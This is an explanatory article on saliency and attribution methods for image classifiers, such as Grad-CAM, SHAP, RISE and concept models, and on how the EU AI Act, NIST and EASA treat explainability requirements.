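# Explainability as a requirement for deployed image classifiers, and the tools that check it

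## Image classifiers and how their outputs are explained

An image classifier is a model that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, and others sort semiconductor wafers by their pattern of defects. Laws, technical standards and certification schemes require deployed classifiers to be explainable, so that people other than the developer can find out why a classifier gave a particular output. Developers usually respond by adding an explanation method, or explainer, which is a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output. For images, this account is usually a heatmap, often called a saliency map or attribution map, which gives each pixel or patch a number for its importance to the output.

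A heatmap is easy to produce but harder to verify, which depends on details of the classifier and the explainer that the heatmap doesn't show.

### From pixels to scores

A colour image $x$ of 224 by 224 pixels enters the model as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The model uses millions of adjustable weights to compute a raw score $f_c(x)$, called the logit, for each class $c$. The softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights on labelled images until the correct class tends to get the highest score. This procedure does not determine which part of the image the model relies on. If most of the malignant moles in a training set lie beside a ruler, the ruler also predicts the label. A feature that predicts the label in the training data, but that the developers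 do not want the model to use, is called a shortcut.

The compute needed to explain a classifier's output depends on how many forward and backward passes the explanation uses. A forward pass runs the model once, from image to scores. A backward pass starts from one score and computes its derivative with respect to every quantity that fed into it, including the pixels if needed. This takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes.

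A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the local pattern matches the filter. Later layers apply more filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. The grids shrink along the way, so one cell in a late layer summarises a large area of the image. The network then averages the last feature maps, or passes them through fully connected layers, to get the class scores. Until this step, the feature maps keep the layout of the image, so the top-left cell of the last feature map still corresponds to the top-left of the image.

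A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a class token that belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights come from the attention matrix $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $Q$ and $K$ are two learned projections of the tokens and $d_k$ is their length. Each layer computes several such matrices in parallel, one per "head". After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small vision transformer on wafer maps of 64 by 64 pixels. Its patches were 4 pixels wide, which gave 256 patch tokens, and it had 12 layers of 3 heads each. They also trained a Swin transformer, a design that restricts attention to local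 windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage. It has no class token and ends in a small spatial grid, so for explanation purposes it is more like a CNN than like the other transformer.

Organisations that keep a classifier in service run it inside an MLOps (machine-learning operations) pipeline, which automatically versions data and code and trains, tests, deploys and monitors a model. A change in the data or the code starts a training run. The resulting model version must pass one or more release gates, which are automated checks such as a minimum accuracy on images kept out of training, before the pipeline deploys it. The pipeline then logs inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when they drift from what the tests covered. It can generate explanations before release, for a few hundred test images, or in live operation, for every prediction. An overnight test can run thousands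 of forward passes on one image, while a system with a camera above a conveyor belt may have only a fraction of a second. Reproducing a heatmap months later requires the exact model version and the exact settings of the explainer. Jia and colleagues had each training run write its full configuration to a file, which documents the model. The explainer has enough settings that they need to be recorded too.

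### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one prediction on one image, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many images, such as whether it generally uses texture or outline to recognise a defect. Nearly all heatmaps are local, and a collection of local explanations is not in itself a global one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the LIME method described below, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that features that matter globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. They proposed an algorithm that selects a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect, which improves coverage but still leaves the person to generalise from them.

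Post-hoc methods explain a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, so that the model has to compute the class score from something a person can read. Post-hoc methods dominate in practice because the classifier already exists and works.

Heatmaps also have a narrower meaning than the word "explanation" suggests. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reserve "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature, and they warn against reading the result causally. Most attribution methods compute how the model's output relates to its inputs, relative to a chosen reference. Their results show what would happen if somebody changed the corresponding thing in the world, say by removing the ruler before taking the photograph, only under assumptions about the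 data that authors rarely state.

For a legal or contractual requirement, the most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. It can be either one without the other, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) explains for breast MRI. A heatmap may highlight a lesion even though altering that region hardly changes the prediction. Or it may be faithful but clinically useless because the model relies on something unrelated to the disease. The second heatmap is the valuable one because it shows what the model relies on, but a reviewer who approves heatmaps by eye will tend to reject it.

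### Heatmaps from gradients

The oldest of the methods in common use takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each input number:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the gradient $g_i$ is large in absolute value, a tiny change to pixel $i$ would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues applied this method to CNNs in 2013. It takes one forward and one backward pass, and it requires access to the model's weights, or at least to software that can differentiate through them. The user only has to choose whether to differentiate the logit or the softmax probability, and how to merge the three colour channels into one number per pixel.

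A derivative gives the slope at one point, but the user wants to know how much the feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example. Let $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen when a classifier is already sure of its answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a second weakness of gradient maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, pixel-level gradient methods gave nearly the same picture whichever animal they were supposed to explain.

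Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat slope by collecting gradients along a whole route. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

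In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the change in the output, $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right total, and they advise users to check the total and raise $m$ if it is off. The check is worth automating, but it catches only numerical errors, not a poor baseline, since completeness holds for any baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because a black image contains no objects and gets a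 score near zero, though they acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also qualify. Because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, a pixel that has the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. A black baseline therefore tends to understate the importance of the darkest part of a very dark mole.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, does not go back to the pixels at all. It stops at a convolutional layer, normally the last, where the features are at their most abstract and the layout of the image is still intact. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $Z$ the number of cells in it. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights, and throws away whatever is negative:

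$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The last step sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other classes. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is about as little computation as an explanation can take. Unlike plain gradients, it gives different maps for the cat and the dog. It needs access to the inside of the network.

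The main setting is the layer, which also fixes the heatmap's resolution. In VGG, a widely used CNN, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and the heatmap looks smooth because it is interpolated. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues report that their maps discriminate less between classes. On the 64-pixel wafer maps used by Jia and colleagues, the final stage of the Swin transformer has 2 by 2 cells, so the entire heatmap is interpolated from only four values. One of their CNNs also produced nearly blank heatmaps. This happens when the weighted sum is negative almost everywhere, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and rescaling cannot recover the ranking of regions. They checked that the gradients at the layer were not zero, which ruled out a programming error.

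Several variants of Grad-CAM change one step of the method. HiResCAM preserves the position of each gradient by multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradients first. For vision transformers, Poolpol and colleagues describe versions of Grad-CAM that treat the patch tokens as the cells of a feature map.

### Attention Rollout

Vision transformers offer a different source of heatmaps, because the attention matrices already record how much each token takes from each other token. Reading off the matrix of the last layer is tempting but misleading, since by then every token has absorbed something from all the others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed to trace the mixing back to the input. Their method, Attention Rollout, averages the attention matrix of each layer over its heads to get $\bar A^{(l)}$.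 A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so part of every token passes through unchanged, and rollout accounts for this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$. Then it multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,\bar A^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R^{(l)}=\hat A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $R^{(L)}$, laid out on the patch grid. The method needs the attention matrices from a single forward pass and no gradients. Multiplying the matrices adds little computation, on the order of $d\cdot n^2$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens according to Abnar and Zuidema. The user has almost nothing to choose, which is convenient but hides two assumptions. The method gives every head equal weight, and it assumes that half of the information takes the direct route. The figure of 0.5 comes from adding the identity and renormalising, and has not been measured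 for the model at hand.

The original evidence came from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb of a sentence is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these scores averaged 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, rollout had almost no advantage, with a correlation with input gradients of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema advised caution in interpreting the weights because of the many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical treatment, is similarly reserved. It uses words like "influence" to describe the propagation that rollout encodes, not how the model's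 internal states actually evolve.

A more practical limitation for classifiers is that rollout's formula does not include the class. Rollout gives one heatmap per image, the same for "malignant" as for "benign", so it cannot show why the classifier chose one class over another. *GMAR* (2025) and a related method, Gradient Attention Rollout, use the gradient of a class score to weight the attention, which makes the map class-specific but requires a backward pass. Rollout also requires a class token and global attention. Jia and colleagues could not apply it to their Swin transformer and used Grad-CAM for that model.

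### Heatmaps from outputs alone

The remaining methods treat the model as a black box. They hide parts of the image, run the model again, and use the changes in its scores to infer which parts mattered. They therefore work for a CNN, a transformer or a model behind a vendor's interface, but they need many forward passes. They also require choosing a fill, which is whatever replaces a hidden region, such as black, blur or a local average. Gradient methods mostly avoid this choice.

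LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first divides the image into a few dozen patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then generates $N$ copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the model's score on every copy. Finally it fits a simple model $g$ to these scores, in practice a linear one, with one weight per superpixel:

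$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels the copy kept. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, as measured by a distance $D$. The fitted weights form the heatmap, and $\Omega$ limits the explanation to at most $K$ superpixels with a non-zero weight.

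Each copy requires one forward pass. In 2016 an explanation for Google's Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes; hardware has improved since, but the passes are still needed. The user has to choose the segmentation algorithm, the fill, the number of samples $N$, the kernel width $\sigma$ and the length $K$. Descriptions of the fill differ. Ribeiro and colleagues describe grey superpixels, while a 2017 paper on SHAP describes LIME as using the average of the neighbouring pixels. Random sampling also makes explanations vary, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainties in fitting a LIME explanation. Some behaviour cannot be explained with superpixels under any settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", where the tone covers the whole image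 and no set of superpixels can express it.

SHAP rests on a result from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide what they have earned together, if some contribute more than others and the value of a contribution depends on who else is there. For an image the players are patches and the earnings are the class score. Let $F$ be the set of $M$ patches and $v(S)$ the score when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of patch $i$ is

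$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

If the patches are uncovered one at a time, the Shapley value of patch $i$ is the rise in the score when that patch appears, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the Shapley value into a general explanation method and showed that LIME and several other methods share its additive form.

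An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of patches, and there are $2^M$ of them. Four patches make 16 subsets. A grid of 14 by 14 patches makes about $10^{59}$. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which draws a sample of subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that lead to the Shapley values:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With four patches, subsets of one or three patches have a weight of 0.25, and subsets of two have a weight of 0.125. Nearly empty images therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

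The user chooses the patches, the number of samples and, most importantly, the meaning of $v(S)$. A classifier needs a complete image, so the hidden patches must be filled with some values. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the visible patches, which would require knowing what the hidden patches probably look like. The usual shortcut is to fill them with values that ignore their surroundings. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph are not.

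RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, drops the fitted model and takes plain averages. It draws $N$ random masks $M_n$ on a coarse grid, enlarges and shifts them, multiplies the image by each one so that the hidden parts go dark, and adds the masks up with the resulting scores as weights:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f_c(x\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

The value at pixel $\lambda$ is, in effect, the average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out this interpretation and explains that it is slightly approximate because enlarged masks have soft edges. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid with an even chance of hiding each cell, and chose the number of masks by trial: 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet50. They report that some maps are still noisy, especially when objects vary in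 size. Their paper also introduced the deletion and insertion scores, the best-known test of a heatmap's faithfulness.

The grid's resolution matters as much as the number of masks. Jia and colleagues used an 8 by 8 grid on their 64-pixel wafer maps, so each cell was 8 pixels wide. On 256-pixel photographs, the same grid has cells 32 pixels wide. They suspected this might be too coarse for fine defects, so they also tried 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 grids.

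| Method | Access to the model | Model runs per image | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients at the input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Logit or probability; merging of colour channels |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the input | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Baseline; number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Layer |
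| Attention Rollout | Attention matrices | 1 forward | Treatment of heads; share of the direct route |
| LIME | Outputs only | One per sample, often 1,000 or more | Segmentation; fill; samples; kernel width; length |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | One per sampled subset; $2^M$ if exact | Patches; fill; samples |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 | Mask grid; share hidden; number of masks |

A factory that photographs 10,000 parts a day would need 80 million extra forward passes daily to explain every prediction using RISE with 8,000 masks. Grad-CAM would add 10,000 partial backward passes. This difference helps explain why live systems tend to use methods that need little computation, while more demanding methods are used in offline tests.

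Attribution methods can give different answers even when none contains a mistake. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the model computes the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number at every point after the baseline on the straight path to the input. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each variable, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both sets of attributions sum to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective.

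Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices: what the absence of a feature means, what reference to compare with, which path to take from reference to input, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. Every attribution method must make at least some of these choices. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods explained the same predictions and the median rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. In a pipeline, a heatmap logged without its baseline, layer, fill or sample count is therefore incomplete, because another engineer could not tell what it measured.

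### An example with four patches

A hypothetical example shows the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. A classifier scores skin images for malignancy. One image consists of four patches: a lesion, a ruler the photographer laid beside it, and two patches of plain skin. The plain skin never affects the score, so the 16 subsets of patches reduce to four cases, depending on whether the lesion and the ruler are included.

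| Visible | Malignancy score |
|---|---|
| Neither lesion nor ruler | 0.10 |
| Lesion only | 0.50 |
| Ruler only | 0.40 |
| Lesion and ruler | 0.90 |

The model has evidently learned a shortcut. The ruler alone lifts the score from 0.10 to 0.40.

To find the Shapley values, uncover the patches in random order. The plain skin adds nothing whenever it appears, so both of its patches get zero, and all that counts is whether the lesion or the ruler comes first. Each happens in half of the 24 possible orders. If the lesion comes first it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40. If it comes after the ruler it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. Hence

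$$\phi_{\text{lesion}}=\tfrac12(0.40)+\tfrac12(0.50)=0.45,\qquad \phi_{\text{ruler}}=\tfrac12(0.30)+\tfrac12(0.40)=0.35$$

The Shapley values of the lesion and the ruler add up to 0.80, the difference between the classifier's scores for the full image (0.90) and the empty one (0.10). Together, the lesion and the ruler raise the score by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.40 and 0.30, and the Shapley calculation splits this extra 0.10 evenly between them.

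Another heatmap might assign the whole 0.80 to the lesion and nothing to the ruler. A dermatologist would find it more convincing, since the lesion is what a dermatologist would look at. It would also pass the completeness check, because 0.80 is the right total. But it would be less faithful, because it implies that covering the ruler would change nothing, when doing so lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50. If the clinic refers patients at 0.60 and above, this patient's referral depends on the ruler, which this heatmap does not show.

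A method that works correctly can produce such a heatmap. LIME with its length $K$ set to 1 would show only the lesion, because it can include just one superpixel and the lesion has the larger effect. If RISE hides every patch half of the time, the average score is 0.70 when the lesion is visible, 0.65 when the ruler is visible and 0.475 when a given patch of plain skin is visible. The raw map therefore gives plain skin more than half the value of the lesion, even though plain skin contributes nothing to the score. The ratio of the ruler's value to the lesion's matches the ratio of their Shapley values, 0.78, only after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

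All these figures are exact for the scores in the table, but those scores depend on what fills the removed part of the image. Replacing the ruler with a black rectangle, a blur or a patch of copied skin could give different scores for "lesion only", and the Shapley values would then change even though the model had not.

### Concepts and prototypes

A heatmap of a skin image shows where the features that influenced the classifier's output are, but not what they are. If a ruler overlaps a lesion in the image, the heatmap cannot show which of the two influenced the output. Concept-based explanations describe these features in everyday terms, such as "irregular border" or "ruler".

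The best-known post-hoc version is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user collects images that show a concept and others that do not, finds the direction in one of the model's layers that separates the two groups, and measures how the class score responds to a small step in that direction. Repeating this over many images gives a global explanation, such as how sensitive the class "malignant" is to rulers in general. A follow-up method, ACE, finds candidate concepts automatically from image segments. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, caution that the results of such methods can change with the example images and the layer, even when the model stays the same. This is similar to the baseline problem, where the explanation changes with the chosen baseline.

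In a concept bottleneck model, one network maps the image to a list of concept scores, and a second, usually simple, classifier computes the class from that list. A doctor can inspect the list, correct an entry and see the class score change. However, somebody has to define the concepts and, in the original design, label the training images with them. Concept embedding models pass more information to the classifier by representing each concept as a vector instead of a single score, with the aim of improving accuracy.

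In principle this makes the explanation faithful, because the class score is computed from the concept scores, but two problems remain. The first is leakage, in which the concept scores pick up extra information about the class during training, so that the score for "irregular border" can reflect more than irregular borders. The second is that a concept score may respond to a part of the image unrelated to the concept. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem with a bottleneck model that produces a heatmap for every concept as part of its own computation, and a class heatmap that is the weighted sum of the concept heatmaps. On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday images with 18 annotated attributes, the model identified 90.2 per cent of concepts and 99.1 per cent of classes correctly, compared with 85.7 and 98.7 per cent for the strongest earlier model in the comparison.

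The location results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between each concept heatmap and the region that annotators had outlined, scaled by accuracy. Their model scored 16.2 per cent, slightly below the earlier model's 17.1, but it did better on a variant of the measure that ignores how much of the outlined region the heatmap misses. For the class heatmaps the overlap was 0.14 per cent, and no model in the comparison did better. Overlap with a human outline also measures plausibility. The design ties the maps to the prediction, but a summary of the whole image also feeds into the concept scores, so the prediction does not depend on the maps alone.

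Prototype models, another built-in design, explain a classification by comparison. During training, the network learns a set of typical image parts, called prototypes, for each class. It then computes how closely the parts of a new image resemble these prototypes and adds the similarities up to a class score. The user sees the matching pairs side by side and can check the arithmetic, but the similarity is a distance between the network's internal features, so it may not reflect the resemblance a person sees. For example, two patches may look alike to a dermatologist because of their colour, when the network matched them because both contain a ruler's edge.

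Mollapour and colleagues conclude that built-in explanations need independent testing just as post-hoc ones do. Their tool hides regions of an image, records how each concept score changes, and fits a local model to those changes, much as LIME does for class scores. They tested it on retinal photographs, using concepts from a segmentation model and from a vision-language model. The segmentation model located concepts more accurately, but the vision-language model's scores for blood vessels were more faithful. Reliability varied between concepts within the same system, so a single pass mark for the whole explanation would have hidden these differences.

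## Why laws and standards require explanations

Lawmakers and standards bodies want explanations for four purposes: finding errors before release, letting an operator overrule the system, letting an affected person contest a decision, and reconstructing an incident. A heatmap or a list of concept scores can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

### What the explanations are for

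Developers who look for errors before release have time, expertise and access to the model, so they can use a slow method such as RISE and work with results that are hard to read. But they need the explanations to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a developer who studies the explanation of a wrong prediction to find out whether the model relies on a spurious feature. An unfaithful explanation hides the source of the error and leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. The developer of the skin classifier with the ruler shortcut needs heatmaps that show the ruler, and needs them for enough images to tell whether the model relies on it regularly or only in one photograph.

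An operator, such as a nurse at a screening clinic, has perhaps a few seconds and one image to decide whether to overrule the classifier. To do so with good reason, the nurse has to recognise which outputs are wrong, and a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee this. A heatmap can correctly mark the lesion whether the classifier is right or wrong about it, in which case it gives the nurse no reason to doubt one output more than the other. If the heatmap also makes every output look well founded, the nurse will overrule the classifier less often than without it.

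A person affected by a decision wants to know why it went against them and what they could dispute. The decision usually depends on more than the classifier's score, such as a threshold, a rule or an official's judgement. The explanation must also concern the outcome in question, so Attention Rollout is not enough on its own, because it gives the same map for every class. The clearest existing duty to explain decisions in this way applies to consumer credit in the United States, not to images. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a lender who refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons", and both the rules and their purpose require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.

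Incident investigations depend more on good records than on any particular explanation method. Investigators arrive weeks or months after an incident and need the input image, the model version, the output and a record of what the operator saw and did. With these they can compute new explanations, even with methods that didn't exist at the time. If the system displayed an explanation during the incident, they also need to reproduce it, because it may have misled the operator. That requires the explainer's settings and, for LIME or RISE, the random seed.

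### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses all four purposes, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. It places most duties on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. A hospital that buys a skin classifier for its clinicians to use is a deployer.

An image classifier can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. One is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, recognising emotions, watching students during examinations, or some uses in policing and border control. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A classifier is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component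 of one, and those laws require a third-party assessment. Software that grades retinal photographs or skin lesions for diagnosis usually qualifies, because EU medical device law requires outside assessment for most diagnostic software.

Most factory inspection systems fall outside Articles 12 to 14 of the Act. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The recitals exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control. The articles would therefore not normally apply to a classifier that sorts semiconductor wafers by defect pattern, whereas one that keeps a lift door open when it recognises a person in the gap could well be a safety component. Because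 much depends on the provider's stated purpose, two factories could have different duties for nearly identical models.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties. According to a guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. One reason given in the recitals is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so a medical classifier could end up with fewer duties than the Act's own text lists. The wording of the articles below dates from 2024.

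**Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitor it after its release, and follow its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article also specifies minimum log contents, which do not include explanations. A provider can satisfy Article 12 without ever computing a heatmap.

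**Article 13** concerns information for deployers. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, quotes the central clause, which requires operation to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's capabilities and limits, the measures for human oversight and the logging mechanisms. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so some high-risk systems may have no such ability. A provider might then argue that error rates for each type of lesion, well-calibrated scores and a day's training are enough for a dermatologist to interpret the output. The article doesn't make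 clear whether that argument would succeed.

**Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For interpretation, providers must take into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This phrase is the closest the four articles come to naming heatmaps, but it also covers prototypes, confidence scores or a display of similar past cases. Annex IV of the Act also requires the provider's technical file to contain an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. An auditor would look there to see why a provider chose Grad-CAM and what the provider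 did to check it.

**Article 86** gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A heatmap alone covers neither. The article excludes critical infrastructure and Annex I products, so the patient whose referral depended on a ruler would ordinarily have no claim under it. It is also outside the chapter that contains the other three articles. It is unclear whether anyone could usefully invoke it before December 2027, while providers don't yet owe deployers the information needed to explain a decision.

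European data protection law may fill part of the gap. A person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. An algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. A clinic where a doctor signs every referral would probably fall outside this rule too.

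None of the four articles prescribes an explanation method or sets a score that an explanation must reach. Article 15 requires the provider to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but no article requires a declared level of faithfulness. The duties still carry penalties. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) lists the maximum fine for most violations as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

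### Guidelines, specifications and draft standards

Much of the Act's vocabulary comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The group set out seven requirements, including transparency, which it divided into traceability, explainability and communication. It wrote that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation, in good time and adapted to their expertise, when a system significantly affects their lives. It conceded that a model's output cannot always be explained, and suggested traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities in such cases. It also acknowledged that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy. The guidelines are voluntary, and the checklist that followed in July 2020 is a self-assessment.

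The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, goes further on what makes an explanation good. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report of September 2021, asks that

1. a system supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
2. the intended audience be able to understand them;
3. they correctly reflect why the system produced the output;
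4. the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

NIST's third principle, "explanation accuracy", amounts to faithfulness. The second is closer to usefulness than to plausibility, since a person can understand an explanation that looks wrong. The report distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. According to the report, decision accuracy has established metrics, while those for explanation accuracy were still being developed. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a random heatmap would satisfy it but fail the third.

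NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) is broader and also voluntary. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and distinguishes both from transparency. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. VDE divides the terms differently, using definitions from ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on software testing. There, transparency means access to the algorithm and data, and explainability means how well somebody understands how the system reached a result. Under these definitions, a company that published its weights and training images could be transparent even if nobody understood how the system made a single prediction.

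The AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, and according to the Omnibus recitals, such products are mostly not directly subject to the Act, but their own laws will later take up requirements corresponding to its Articles 8 to 15. These include the articles on logs, information and oversight, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most detailed work. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a human and systems that work with one as a team. EASA splits explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand the model during development and after an event, whereas a pilot needs understandable, reliable and relevant information at the right level of detail and at the right moment.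 This split matches two of the purposes above almost exactly, and it makes timing part of the requirement, since a runway detector's heatmap that appears after landing could help an investigator but not the pilot. For its objectives, EASA suggests anticipated means of compliance, which are processes, documents or methods it would expect to accept as evidence. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal to turn this work into detailed specifications.

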